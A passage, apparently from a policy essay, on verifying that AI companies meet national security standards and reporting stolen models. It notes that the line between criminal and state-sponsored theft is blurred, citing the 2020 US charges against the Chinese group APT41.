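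Outsiders could compare the two national standards, but they would rarely learn whether companies met them. Reporting stolen models through the incident channel would help, if companies detected the thefts. The distinction between criminals and spies is also unreliable. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged members of APT41, a Chinese hacking group, alleging that they stole for their own profit under official protection. If a group like that took an American model, Beijing could call the theft an ordinary crime, but Washington would probably not believe this unless China arrested the thieves.
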